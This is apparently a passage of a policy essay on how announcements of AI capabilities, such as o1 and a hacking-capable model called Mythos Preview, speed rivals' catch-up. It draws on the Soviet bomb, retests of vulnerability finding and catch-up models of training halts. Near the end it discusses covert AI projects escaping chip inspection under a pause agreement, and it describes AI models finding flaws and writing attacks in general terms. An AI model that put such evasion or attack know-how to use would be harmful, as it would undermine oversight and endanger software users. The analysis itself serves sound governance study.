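A hint about how to build a capability can matter as much as proof that it exists. Suppose a follower sees five possible approaches, only one of which works. Spending its whole budget on the right one would give it a 10% chance of success each month, and that chance is proportional to what it spends on that approach. The table shows what happens if it splits its budget evenly among the approaches it pursues.

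| What the follower does | Chance per month | Chance within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues all five approaches | 2% | 11% |
| Doubles its budget and pursues all five | 4% | 22% |
| Keeps its budget and pursues two, including the right one | 5% | 26% |
| Doubles its budget and pursues the same two | 10% | 47% |

Learning roughly how the leader achieved the capability lets a follower narrow its search. In this example, that helps slightly more than doubling the budget, which a follower might do if it learned only that the capability is valuable. This advantage may be larger in practice, because doubling the number of people and chips rarely doubles the results.

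A hint that narrows the search to two approaches helps only if they are at least 43% likely to include the right one. A follower that picked two of the five approaches at random would have a 40% chance of including the right one, and its chance of succeeding within six months would be slightly below the 11% it gets from pursuing all five.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

On August 6, 1945, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Two weeks later, Stalin set up a Special Committee to build a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. The historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the August bombings proved such a weapon could be built.

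Stalin's government already knew a great deal about the bomb by then. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of a book by the historian David Holloway, reports that a spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, later supplied a sketch of the bomb and key details of implosion, the method of setting it off. He also reported that the Americans planned a test in July 1945.

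Even so, Soviet leaders felt no urgency. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. After Hiroshima, Stalin told the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like". According to Ord, the project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. The CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on it.

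Spies had already told Soviet leaders how the Americans were building the bomb, so Hiroshima seems to have convinced them mainly that it was worth building. The end of the war also freed people and money, so Hiroshima can't account for all of the Soviet program's growth. An AI announcement would probably have a weaker effect on governments, because destroying a city is a far more forceful demonstration than publishing test results.

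Holloway concludes that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean that spying saved about 16 to 40 months. An essay published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cites estimates of about two years. Both figures may be too low, because historians didn't identify a fourth spy in the American project, Oscar Seborer, until 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019).

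Historians have not put a similar figure on Hiroshima's contribution to the Soviet bomb, and the causes are hard to separate. The stolen designs were more useful once Stalin had given the scientists money to use them. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists could use the designs only because their own research was already advanced.

Materials and industry determined how quickly the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb. Gordin writes that an American-led trust had secured 97% of the world's known uranium, which greatly slowed the Soviet project. Kurchatov thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

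Less than a week after Hiroshima, the American government also published the Smyth Report, an official history that described the project in general terms. The United States had tried several ways of separating uranium in parallel, and readers could learn from the report which of them had gone into production. That could have narrowed another country's search, as in the example of the five approaches, but Soviet spies had already obtained much more detail.

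Britain's experience suggests that know-how was not the main obstacle. British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, the American project's laboratory, so Britain knew that a bomb was possible and knew a good deal about how to build one. In 1946 the United States passed a law that cut off nuclear cooperation, even with Britain. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952, more than three years after the first Soviet test. The Soviet Union had committed to building a bomb sooner and put far more people to work on it.

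By Gordin's count, the Americans built the atomic bomb in three and a half years, and no country has since done it faster. Later countries knew the bomb was possible, but they still had to find uranium and build factories. An AI developer trying to match a rival's capability has a much easier task if it already owns enough chips, so leading developers can probably respond faster than the history of the bomb suggests.

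Most American forecasts overestimated how long the Soviets would need to build an atomic bomb. In November 1945, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years. Gordin observes that the people with the most secret information tended to give the longest forecasts. Groves knew how much industrial work the bomb had taken, but he hadn't allowed for how far Stalin would go to get one. An AI company could likewise overestimate its lead if it knows how hard its own breakthrough was but doesn't allow for how far its rivals will go to match it.

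### The four-minute mile

A popular story from athletics makes the existence-proof effect look very strong. Runners supposedly believed no one could run a mile in under four minutes until Roger Bannister ran 3:59.4 on May 6, 1954, and dozens of others are said to have done it within a year.

The results don't support this. Only one other man, the Australian John Landy, broke four minutes in the next twelve months. He ran 3:58.0 46 days after Bannister's race, but he had already run 4:02.1 in December 1952 and had repeatedly come close to that time since. In his record race he also had strong competition from Chris Chataway, who had set the pace for Bannister. Three more men broke four minutes in a single race on May 28, 1955. By the end of 1956, about ten had done it.

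The mile record had stood at 4:01.4 for almost nine years before Bannister's run, which is where the idea of a mental barrier comes from. But the delay was also due to the war, which had disrupted athletics in most countries, and to Sweden's ban on its two best milers, Gunder Hägg and Arne Andersson, for accepting money.

The mile record did not fall unusually fast after Bannister first broke four minutes. It fell by 4.9 seconds between his run and Herb Elliott's 3:54.5 in August 1958, about as much as the 5.0 seconds Hägg and Andersson had cut from it between 1942 and 1945. Bannister may have encouraged other runners, but better training and stronger competition are enough to explain the times.

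### How AI developers reacted to o1 and Mythos Preview

At least one AI developer, Moonshot, has described changing its priorities after OpenAI announced o1. In January 2025, Moonshot researcher Flood Sung wrote about how the company had developed its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5. More than a year earlier, one of Moonshot's founders had shown that small models could do difficult arithmetic if they wrote out long chains of reasoning. Moonshot had not made this a high priority, partly because of the cost, and had instead worked on letting its models read longer documents.

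Moonshot therefore already had some evidence that long reasoning worked. It learned from o1 that the method was also worth the money, which makes this a good example of Bostrom's attention hazard. In a November 2024 paper on their model Marco-o1, researchers at Alibaba wrote that o1 had set off a surge of interest in reasoning models. DeepSeek probably needed less encouragement, since it had published its main training algorithm before OpenAI announced o1.

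There is less evidence that Mythos Preview changed rivals' plans. Epoch AI counts OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, and Anthropic's project as part of a surge in spending on finding software flaws. But OpenAI's models were already among the best at hacking in February 2026, so OpenAI might have started Daybreak anyway. Z.ai's work on hacking puzzles could also be a reaction to Mythos Preview, but Z.ai hasn't explained why it started this work.

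Companies and researchers that build security tools around other developers' models have reacted more openly. Fort wrote that the Mythos announcement "validates the category" in which Aisle works and brings money and large companies into it. *Code-Augur* (2026) presents a tool for finding flaws as an alternative for people who can't use Mythos Preview.

### Retesting the models one already has

The quickest way to respond to an announcement is to test existing models on the leader's examples. Aisle did this within two days. Fort took flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight.

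In one test, all eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. The smallest model used only 3.6 billion parameters per token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. A subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system was much harder. One open-weight model from OpenAI explained it fully, while a model from Alibaba called the code safe.

Fort had given the models only the function (a short, self-contained part of the program) that contained the flaw, along with some explanation of what the function did. He acknowledged that this was not the same as finding the flaw in a whole program. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much this help mattered by giving five existing models the entire file that contained each of the two flaws. Each model made eight attempts per flaw. The models gave no complete and correct answer in these 80 attempts.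 They named the right function as their main finding and explained part of the problem in only three.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a more controlled test on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. For each flaw, they gave three models the right file, tools for reading the code and three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 in none. They call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the model identifier they give belongs to Opus 4, from May 2025, so its result is weak evidence about newer Claude models. They limited each attempt to 15 minutes per stage, whereas Anthropic had used a larger search with many attempts.

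| Test | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort | The flawed function, with some context | 8 of 8 models found the FreeBSD flaw |
| Semgrep | The flawed function | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the FreeBSD flaw in every attempt |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No complete answers in 80 attempts on two flaws |
| David and Gervais | The whole file, with tools for reading code | 6 correct answers in 54 attempts on six flaws |

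The difference is clearest with Kimi K2. It reported the flaw in all three repeated runs when Fort's team gave it the FreeBSD function, but missed it in all three runs when David and Gervais gave it the two files containing the flaw, about 2,900 lines in total.

Even Kimi K2's success with the function may be misleading. After a reader's challenge, Fort repeated the test with the repaired code. Kimi K2 and two other models still reported a flaw in every run, and only one of the six models was right every time. A model that calls most code dangerous will catch real flaws, but its reports will be of little use.

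Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of which have serious flaws. A model that catches all five but also flags a third of the safe functions produces more than 3,300 false alarms, all of which somebody then has to check. Fort accepts this but argues that a good system around the model can do the checking, which would make it worthwhile to scan everything with cheap models.

Aisle has some evidence for this from real software. It says its system had found more than 180 flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025, and that the projects' maintainers or other outsiders had confirmed them. *"Mythos" at Home* reports that Aisle and Anthropic were each credited with three flaws in the same FreeBSD release cycle. Aisle sells this system and chose the comparison, but anyone can check the credits in public security notices. Much of the ability to find flaws therefore existed before the Mythos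 announcement, at least among specialists.

*Code-Augur* provides similar evidence. Using DeepSeek V4 Pro as its model, the tool found a flaw in the encryption software wolfSSL that Mythos Preview had already found. The search took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39. But the tool's developers chose a program they knew had a flaw, and searching many programs would cost far more.

Some commentators claimed more than these tests showed. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, wrote that a smaller, cheaper model was "just as good" if the user gave it more guidance. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people often cited Aisle's results to support claims Aisle hadn't made. Nobody had shown that a cheap model could find the same flaws if a user simply gave it a large program to search.

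Writing a working attack is harder than finding a flaw. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes retests with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and argues that public models already have the main abilities. But The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that both Vidoc and Aisle leave open whether Mythos Preview is better at building attacks. In the FreeBSD case, Mythos Preview fitted a long attack into a small space by splitting it across 15 requests. None of Fort's models suggested this, although some suggested other solutions, which he didn't test.

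Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from the public evidence. It found a clear jump in Mythos Preview's ability to write attacks but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in it. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier AI tools had.

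A developer that retested its models after learning of the capability might report within days that they had crossed a threshold for finding flaws. Retesting would be much less likely to show that they had crossed a threshold for writing attacks.

### When a demonstration holds others back

A demonstration can also lead people to fix the weaknesses that the new capability exploits. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations reported 142% more serious software flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Epoch AI cautions that the increase may reflect a sharp rise in spending as well as a better model, but in either case the announcement and the money that came with it helped defenders.

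These repairs reduce the damage the same capability can do once a follower develops it, but only for flaws that somebody has fixed and users who have installed the repair. They don't slow the follower's progress towards the capability.

Sometimes a demonstration persuades other researchers to stop. In 1974, two years after the American biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from different organisms, he and other scientists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments of this kind. Researchers largely complied until attendees at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975.

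In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2019, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to do something similar, but Russia's health ministry called the plan premature.

Biologists depend on universities, public funding and journals, all of which can refuse to support an experiment. AI companies earn money from customers who want more capable models, and in most countries they can train those models without anyone's approval. A follower is therefore more likely to show restraint if the law requires it or its competitors face the same limits.

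### Public announcement or private notice

A leading developer could avoid encouraging its rivals to pursue a dangerous capability by telling only governments and the companies that need to fix their software, because rivals that don't hear about the capability have no new reason to change their plans.

Suppose that an announcement would raise a follower's monthly chance of success from 2% to 4%. If the leader announces at once, the follower's six-month chance is 22%. If the leader manages to keep the news private for the first three months, it falls to

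$$1-0.98^3\times0.96^3\approx17\%.$$

The delay would roughly halve the announcement's effect over those six months. This estimate assumes nobody leaks the news, which is hard to ensure when many organisations have to know. Anthropic gave access to at least 51 organisations. If each had a 2% chance of leaking in the first month, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 64%.

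Notifying partners privately about Mythos Preview would also have informed Anthropic's competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the partners because they run software and cloud services that much of the world depends on, but all three also develop AI models. A leading developer can ask such partners to keep the news from their AI researchers, but it can't easily check whether they do.

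Secrecy can reveal that there is something to hide. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear topics, according to a review of Holloway's book, *Stalin and the Bomb*. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A sudden wave of fixes to widely used software could similarly reveal the existence of a new hacking model.

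Private warnings are also easy to ignore. In 1941, Britain sent the American government a report explaining that a uranium bomb was feasible. According to Ord, Lyman Briggs, who led the American programme, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The United States committed to the project only after the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain and told leading American physicists about the results. A software company that receives a private warning about future AI attacks may similarly do little until its customers and shareholders hear it too.

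Public notice reaches people the leader doesn't know about, including the maintainers of small open-source projects. It also lets outsiders question the leader's claims, as Aisle and Semgrep did. A leader can keep some of these benefits by announcing that the capability exists but withholding examples until the affected companies have made repairs. Rivals would still learn that the capability is achievable and valuable, but they would have less to guide their search.

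A private warning might not have prevented the Soviet bomb. On July 24, 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than two weeks later, so nobody can know what Stalin would have done with only the private warning. Carnegie Quarterly reports Holloway's view that fuller information would probably not have led Stalin to accept international control, because he would still have wanted his own bomb.

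A rule that halts the leading developer's training makes secrecy even harder. Rivals would notice if the developer suddenly cancelled a release, stopped buying computing power and let its researchers leave. Even if the developer and the regulator said nothing, rivals could infer what the developer had found, as Flerov did from the missing papers.

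## Putting the channels together in a model of catch-up time

One equation in Gan's paper estimates how long a leader would stay ahead if it halted. It splits a follower's progress into what the follower works out for itself and what it learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Distillation, publications, leaks and hires can all count as diffusion, so the equation can add these channels together.

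In Gan's model, the leader and follower are countries. The model starts when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering (0 on Gan's capability index) and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field (1). The results therefore illustrate how catching up works and aren't forecasts for Mythos Preview.

### Own research and diffusion

While the follower is behind, it advances each month by

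$$\dot F_B = a\,e^{\gamma t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,(F-F_B),$$

where $F$ is the leader's level and $F_B$ the follower's.

The first term is the follower's own research. Its initial speed is $a$, and the factor $e^{\gamma t}$ increases that speed as the follower acquires chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months but that research speed grows only with the square root of computing power, so $e^{\gamma t}$ doubles once a year. The ratio $\phi(F_B)/\phi(0)$ represents how much better AI helps researchers. It rises tenfold over the whole index, but only from 0.87 to 1 while the follower closes the initial gap.

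The second term is diffusion. Each month the follower closes a fraction $\delta$ of the remaining gap by learning from the leader, and Gan sets $\delta$ at 10.6%. The follower therefore gains less from diffusion as the gap narrows, and nothing once it has drawn level.

### Why a six-month lead lasts twelve months

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and moving just as fast, so it makes one month of progress each month. In a simplified version of the model, where the follower's own research stays constant, about 0.8 months of that progress comes from diffusion and 0.2 months from its own research.

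Then the leader halts. Once the follower has closed half the gap, there is half as much left to learn, and diffusion adds only 0.4 a month. Near the end the follower depends almost entirely on its own research, at 0.2 a month. It closes the first half of the gap in just under four months and the second half in just over eight. In general the time is

$$T=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right),$$

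where $G_0$ is the gap when the leader halts.

This result depends on the assumption that diffusion shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the follower could keep learning at its initial rate, it would catch up in six months. The assumption is reasonable for general ability, because a follower tends to learn the easy things first. It is less convincing for a single skill, because a follower with full access to a model that writes good attacks could keep collecting examples until its own model wrote them equally well.

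### The diffusion share comes from assumptions

In Gan's full calibration, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. This share wasn't measured but follows from two estimates in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The group thinks that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It thinks catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It doesn't show how it arrived at the one-year estimate.

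Gan took a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time as targets and solved for the values of $a$ and $\delta$ that produce both. The 12 months is therefore an input to the model, and the 81% is the diffusion share implied if that input is right. Small changes in the inputs change this share substantially. In the simplified version, a four-month lead with the same catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94%, and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

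The 81% figure may be too high. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which is how fast the leader would be with 1.7% of its computing power under Gan's square-root rule. Epoch AI describes the Chinese companies it studied as having roughly a tenth of the leaders' computing power, which would give about 32% of the leader's speed under the same rule. Gan also reports versions in which the follower does more of its own research and learns less from the leader. The two closest to this case have catch-up times of 9.1 and 7.6 months, so a halt might provide eight or nine months instead of 12.

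### What a trigger event could add

A trigger event could raise either term. Leaks, new hires or a better supply of transcripts would increase $\delta$. Learning that a capability is possible would increase the follower's own research if the follower responded by working harder or narrowing its search.

To see how much this matters, hold the ratio $\phi(F_B)/\phi(0)$ at 1 and keep the leader halted. The gap $G$ then changes by

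$$\frac{dG}{dt}=-a\,e^{\gamma t}-\delta G.$$

Multiplying by $e^{\delta t}$, integrating and setting the gap to zero gives

$$T=\frac{1}{\gamma+\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{(\gamma+\delta)\,G_0}{a}\right).$$

Gan's values are $G_0=0.0585$, $a=0.001616$, $\gamma=0.0578$ and $\delta=0.1063$. At baseline, $\gamma+\delta$ is 0.1641 and the fraction inside the logarithm is 5.94, so

$$T=\frac{\ln 6.94}{0.1641}\approx 11.8\ \text{months}.$$

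This is slightly below Gan's 12 months because it leaves out the small productivity effect. Changing one or both terms gives the other rows.

| Case | Own research, $a$ | Diffusion, $\delta$ | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diffusion | 0.0016 | 0 | 19.5 months |
| Baseline | 0.0016 | 10.6% | 11.8 months |
| Diffusion doubled | 0.0016 | 21.3% | 8.8 months |
| Own research doubled | 0.0032 | 10.6% | 8.4 months |
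| Both doubled | 0.0032 | 21.3% | 6.6 months |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how much an announcement raises either term. Doubling either term is a large change, and a 10% rise would save the follower only about two weeks.

Doubling the speed of its own research is especially hard for a follower limited to the chips it already owns, because under the square-root rule it would need four times as much computing power. A follower that already uses half its chips to improve its models, as Gan's leader does, could at most double that computing power by taking chips from everything else. This would make its research about 1.4 times as fast and cut the catch-up time to 10 months. A hint that narrows the search, as in the example of the five approaches, could have a larger effect without extra chips. So could moving researchers from other projects to the capability the leader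 demonstrated, although the follower would then fall behind elsewhere.

An increase in diffusion or in the follower's own research shortens catch-up time less if it comes later. The fastest hires take about four months to affect a new model. If diffusion doubles only after four months, the catch-up time is 10.2 months instead of 8.8, because the follower has already closed much of the gap and has less left to learn. Doubling own research after four months gives 9.1 months instead of 8.4. Slow channels such as hiring therefore lose about half their effect on catch-up time, while a late increase in the follower's own effort keeps most of its effect.

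### If the leader keeps going

Most trigger events do not lead to a halt. Anthropic, for example, followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5. When the leader advances at a steady speed $v$, the gap in the simplified model settles at

$$G^*=\frac{v-a}{\delta}.$$

With the values that gave a six-month lead, doubling diffusion eventually reduces the gap to three months, and doubling the follower's own research reduces it to four and a half. Diffusion matters more here than after the leader halts because the leader keeps producing new things to learn. But however fast diffusion is, the follower can catch up with a leader that is still advancing only if its own research is faster than the leader's.

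The same formula can be used to estimate roughly how much of $\delta$ is distillation. Saif Khan estimated that the gap between Chinese and American models could almost double without distillation. The gap doubles when $\delta$ halves, so his estimate would mean that distillation accounts for about half of all diffusion, and publications, leaks, hires and everything else for the other half. This result is only as reliable as Khan's estimate, whose method is unknown.

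### Training runs and other missing pieces

In the equation, a follower improves a little every day, but real developers improve in steps. If a new training run takes three months, as in Epoch AI's example, a follower can't have a newly pre-trained model any sooner, even if it learned the leader's whole method on the day of the announcement.

This three-month floor makes little difference to a follower that needs eight or 12 months anyway. It matters for close rivals, but they can often catch up sooner. A developer with a good base model can distil a skill into it within weeks, or retest its current model and find that it already has the skill. A close rival may also have a suitable training run under way when it learns of the capability. So the floor applies only to a capability that needs a new base model.

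The equation also leaves out the computing power that diffusion requires. A follower needs chips to train on copied outputs and to find out which borrowed techniques work on its own models. MiniMax's and Z.ai's heavy spending on experiments suggests that copying doesn't remove this need. For a follower with few chips, doubling the supply of leaked methods would probably save less than the three months in the table.

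Gan estimates that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, would add 1.3 months to the catch-up time, while halving diffusion would add 2.9 months. These estimates seem to favour protecting secrets over restricting chips, but the ranking depends partly on the assumed 81% and on the assumption that chips have no effect on diffusion. If a shortage of chips also slows copying, chip controls would delay the follower by more than the model estimates.

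The catch-up model also omits knowledge that flows back to the leader. Epoch AI points out that large AI companies still follow the academic literature and can also copy smaller developers, especially those that publish their models. A halted leader could read its followers' papers and be ready to use their findings when it restarts.

Even without this, Gan's leader recovers quickly. In one case, a follower starts advancing at the beginning of a 36-month pause and overtakes the waiting leader. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the end of the index first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is slow and it has nobody to learn from once it is in front. Whether being overtaken matters depends on what the follower can do while it is ahead. A few months could matter a great deal if its model can hack critical software.

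### Whether copying can make up for a shortage of chips

Epoch AI argues that copying probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power, mainly because a technique narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become three times as efficient, the leader still has ten times as much effective computing power.

A follower could try to invent better methods than the leaders. A shortage of computing power pushes it to take risks on ideas that save it, and DeepSeek's algorithms show that this can work. But testing ideas also takes computing power, and the leaders have more of it. They can probably hire the best researchers, and some inventions help more at larger scale, such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

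Copying the leader's methods helps a follower catch up, but the leader can also copy the follower's methods, and it moves further ahead while the follower trains. Distillation favors the follower most of the three approaches because only the follower gains from it, but Epoch AI thinks the saving is several-fold, not tenfold. It adds that the saving can be much larger for a narrow skill, and a dangerous capability may be one.

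The argument concerns followers trying to catch up with a leader that keeps advancing. If the leader stops, a follower with a tenth of the computing power can catch up at a slower pace, given enough time, and computing gets cheaper in the meantime.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how capabilities spread as training gets cheaper. Chips perform more calculations per dollar each year, and better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs let more developers afford any given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect, and give every developer more performance for the same money, the performance effect. Developers with the most money therefore tend to find dangerous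 capabilities first, and others reach them later.

The rates in the paper allow a rough calculation. Chips used for machine learning doubled in value for money about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing power needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could then afford the same result after

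$$\frac{\log_2 10}{\tfrac12+\tfrac{12}{9}}\approx 1.8\ \text{years},$$

or 22 months. This is close to what happened with GPT-3, since the company Mosaic claimed two years later that it could match the model for a tenth of the price.

The calculation assumes the follower gets every improvement in algorithms. With cheaper chips alone, it would need 6.6 years. Much of what looks like a common cause, such as falling costs, therefore depends on people sharing methods. Pilz and colleagues note that the leading developers now publish far less, and think efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees who change companies.

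They also describe what happens at a performance ceiling, where better models stop being more useful. The leader gains nothing from further progress while costs keep falling for everyone else, so smaller developers gradually catch up. A halt creates this kind of ceiling only for the leader.

### When leads grow instead of shrinking

In Gan's model, a follower always catches a leader that halts for long enough. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, asks when a lead might instead keep growing. The study models two economic blocs with very advanced AI and follows the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely their economies use AI, and in hardware. Once the leader's initial advantages have worn off, the quality gap $x$ and the deployment gap $z$ change by

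$$\dot x=\lambda_x x+\beta z,\qquad \dot z=\rho x+\lambda_z z,$$

as long as hardware is plentiful. Negative values of $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ mean that each gap tends to close by itself, for instance through imitation. The value of $\beta$ is how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and $\rho$ is how much better AI encourages wider use.

The blocs converge if imitation is strong enough, but if $\beta\rho$ is greater than $\lambda_x\lambda_z$, the lead reinforces itself and they diverge. Suppose $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are both −0.14 a year, so their product is about 0.02. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps close. If both are 0.2, the product is 0.04 and the gaps grow, even though knowledge is still spreading to the follower. The blocs can also diverge if better AI speeds up AI research enough to make $\lambda_x$ positive, or if the leader spends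 its extra income on hardware faster than the follower can.

With Sytsma's example value of −0.14, a quality gap would take about five years to halve by itself. With Gan's $\delta$, diffusion alone would halve the gap in six and a half months. The two values needn't agree, because Sytsma models whole economies, but they differ by a factor of nine and neither is a measurement. If Gan's $\delta$ were as low as Sytsma's example, the catch-up time would be about 18 months, nearly as long as with no diffusion.

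The study is most useful for understanding what happens after a leader stops training. The leader can still have more customers, income and chips than its followers, so a follower that matches its best model could fall behind again soon after the leader restarts.

### What different halts would do

The 12-month figure in Gan's model is for a halt by every frontier developer in the leading country. If only one company halts, its closest rivals continue. OpenAI matched one of Mythos Preview's best-known results within about a month, so if Anthropic had halted alone in April 2026, another company would have had a similar model almost at once. Other followers could then have learned from OpenAI, as Z.ai did when it switched from Anthropic's guarded model to models with weaker safeguards. The table compares a halt by one company with wider halts, using Gan's figures where they exist.

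| Who halts | What followers can do | Time until a follower draws level |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Close rivals keep training, and others learn from them | Weeks to a few months |
| The leading country's developers, while still selling access | Keep distilling existing models | About 12 months |
| The leading country's developers, which also withdraw their models | Use publications, hires and outputs already collected | About 15 months if distillation is half of diffusion |
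| All countries, each at its present level | Advance only in secret | 12 months for a secret advance at the start, 5.7 after two years |
| All countries, at a common ceiling | Catch up but not go further | About 12 months |

The AI Futures Project argues that an American halt would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer advances to steal. Gan's equation supports this. A follower that was keeping pace slows down as it runs out of things to learn, and in the simplified version it ends up at about a fifth of its former speed. The slowdown matters less for the threshold that the leader has already crossed than for later ones, which the follower would have to reach mostly by itself.

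The project also thinks the halt could widen the American lead in the long run if companies used the time to improve their security. Without the halt, China might steal a much more capable model soon after an American company built it. That is plausible, but it requires security to improve faster than attackers do, and a halt would also give thieves longer to go after the same models before newer ones replaced them.

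**Halting training but selling access.** The simplest halt that the AI Futures Project proposes would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Companies would keep earning money, and inspectors could check compliance fairly easily. But followers could still distill the models, and the halt might even encourage this, since companies with more capacity to sell could lower their prices or raise their usage limits. Withdrawing the most dangerous models would add about three months to catch-up time if distillation accounts for half of diffusion. The effect would be delayed, because followers could keep training on the transcripts they already had. Keeping those models on sale with strong safeguards might achieve much of the same benefit while sacrificing less.

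**Slowing down instead of stopping.** A leader could also keep a small research programme going. In Gan's calibration, the leader needs to use only 0.86% of its computing power to improve its models to stay ahead indefinitely, because the follower's own research is so slow. If the follower did as much research as a tenth of the leader's computing power would allow, the minimum would be about 5%. Another of the AI Futures Project's proposals happens to leave 5%, after reserving 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. But a leader that does only the minimum eventually loses almost all of its lead, and then has no time to respond if the follower speeds up.

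**When everyone halts.** If every country pauses, the gap between them stays the same, but Gan assumes that they keep acquiring chips, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. A follower that starts in secret on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. One that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to notice a violation would be quick enough at the start but too slow a year later. Limiting the growth in chips would make the catch-up time shrink more slowly.

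A common ceiling, which only forbids models above a certain level, has a different weakness: followers can legally catch up to that level, and the leader's head start is gone within about a year. If the agreement then collapsed, many developers would restart from the same point. The leader would still have any advantage in chips, but its rivals would already know how to reach its level.

In Gan's risk estimates, a longer agreement still reduces risk more than a unilateral halt. The estimated chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both do. But a shared pause can continue after 12 months, and a 24-month one lowers the chance to 7%. Gan assumed the starting risk, and also that the danger ends when the first country reaches the top of the index. If the other country's development remains dangerous after that,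 the risk is still 79% with a 24-month shared pause.

**Leaks to covert projects.** The AI Futures Project's longer proposal, Plan A, has the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A covert project might use some of the rest. Plan A describes a hypothetical one with the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with roughly 100 million used openly for AI research. By Gan's square-root rule, it could do research about 7% as fast as the open projects.

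How dangerous a covert project becomes depends heavily on what leaks to it. A covert team can copy a better algorithm but not 100 million chips, so Plan A calls for the open projects to improve mainly by using more computing power and to rely less on new algorithms. This precaution is especially important because the plan would make all AI research public, which helps inspectors but gives a covert team the same papers as everyone else. The Plan A team published its analysis of covert projects separately. *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions about the proposal, calls that analysis a current best guess and says that many team members had different intuitions about the subject.
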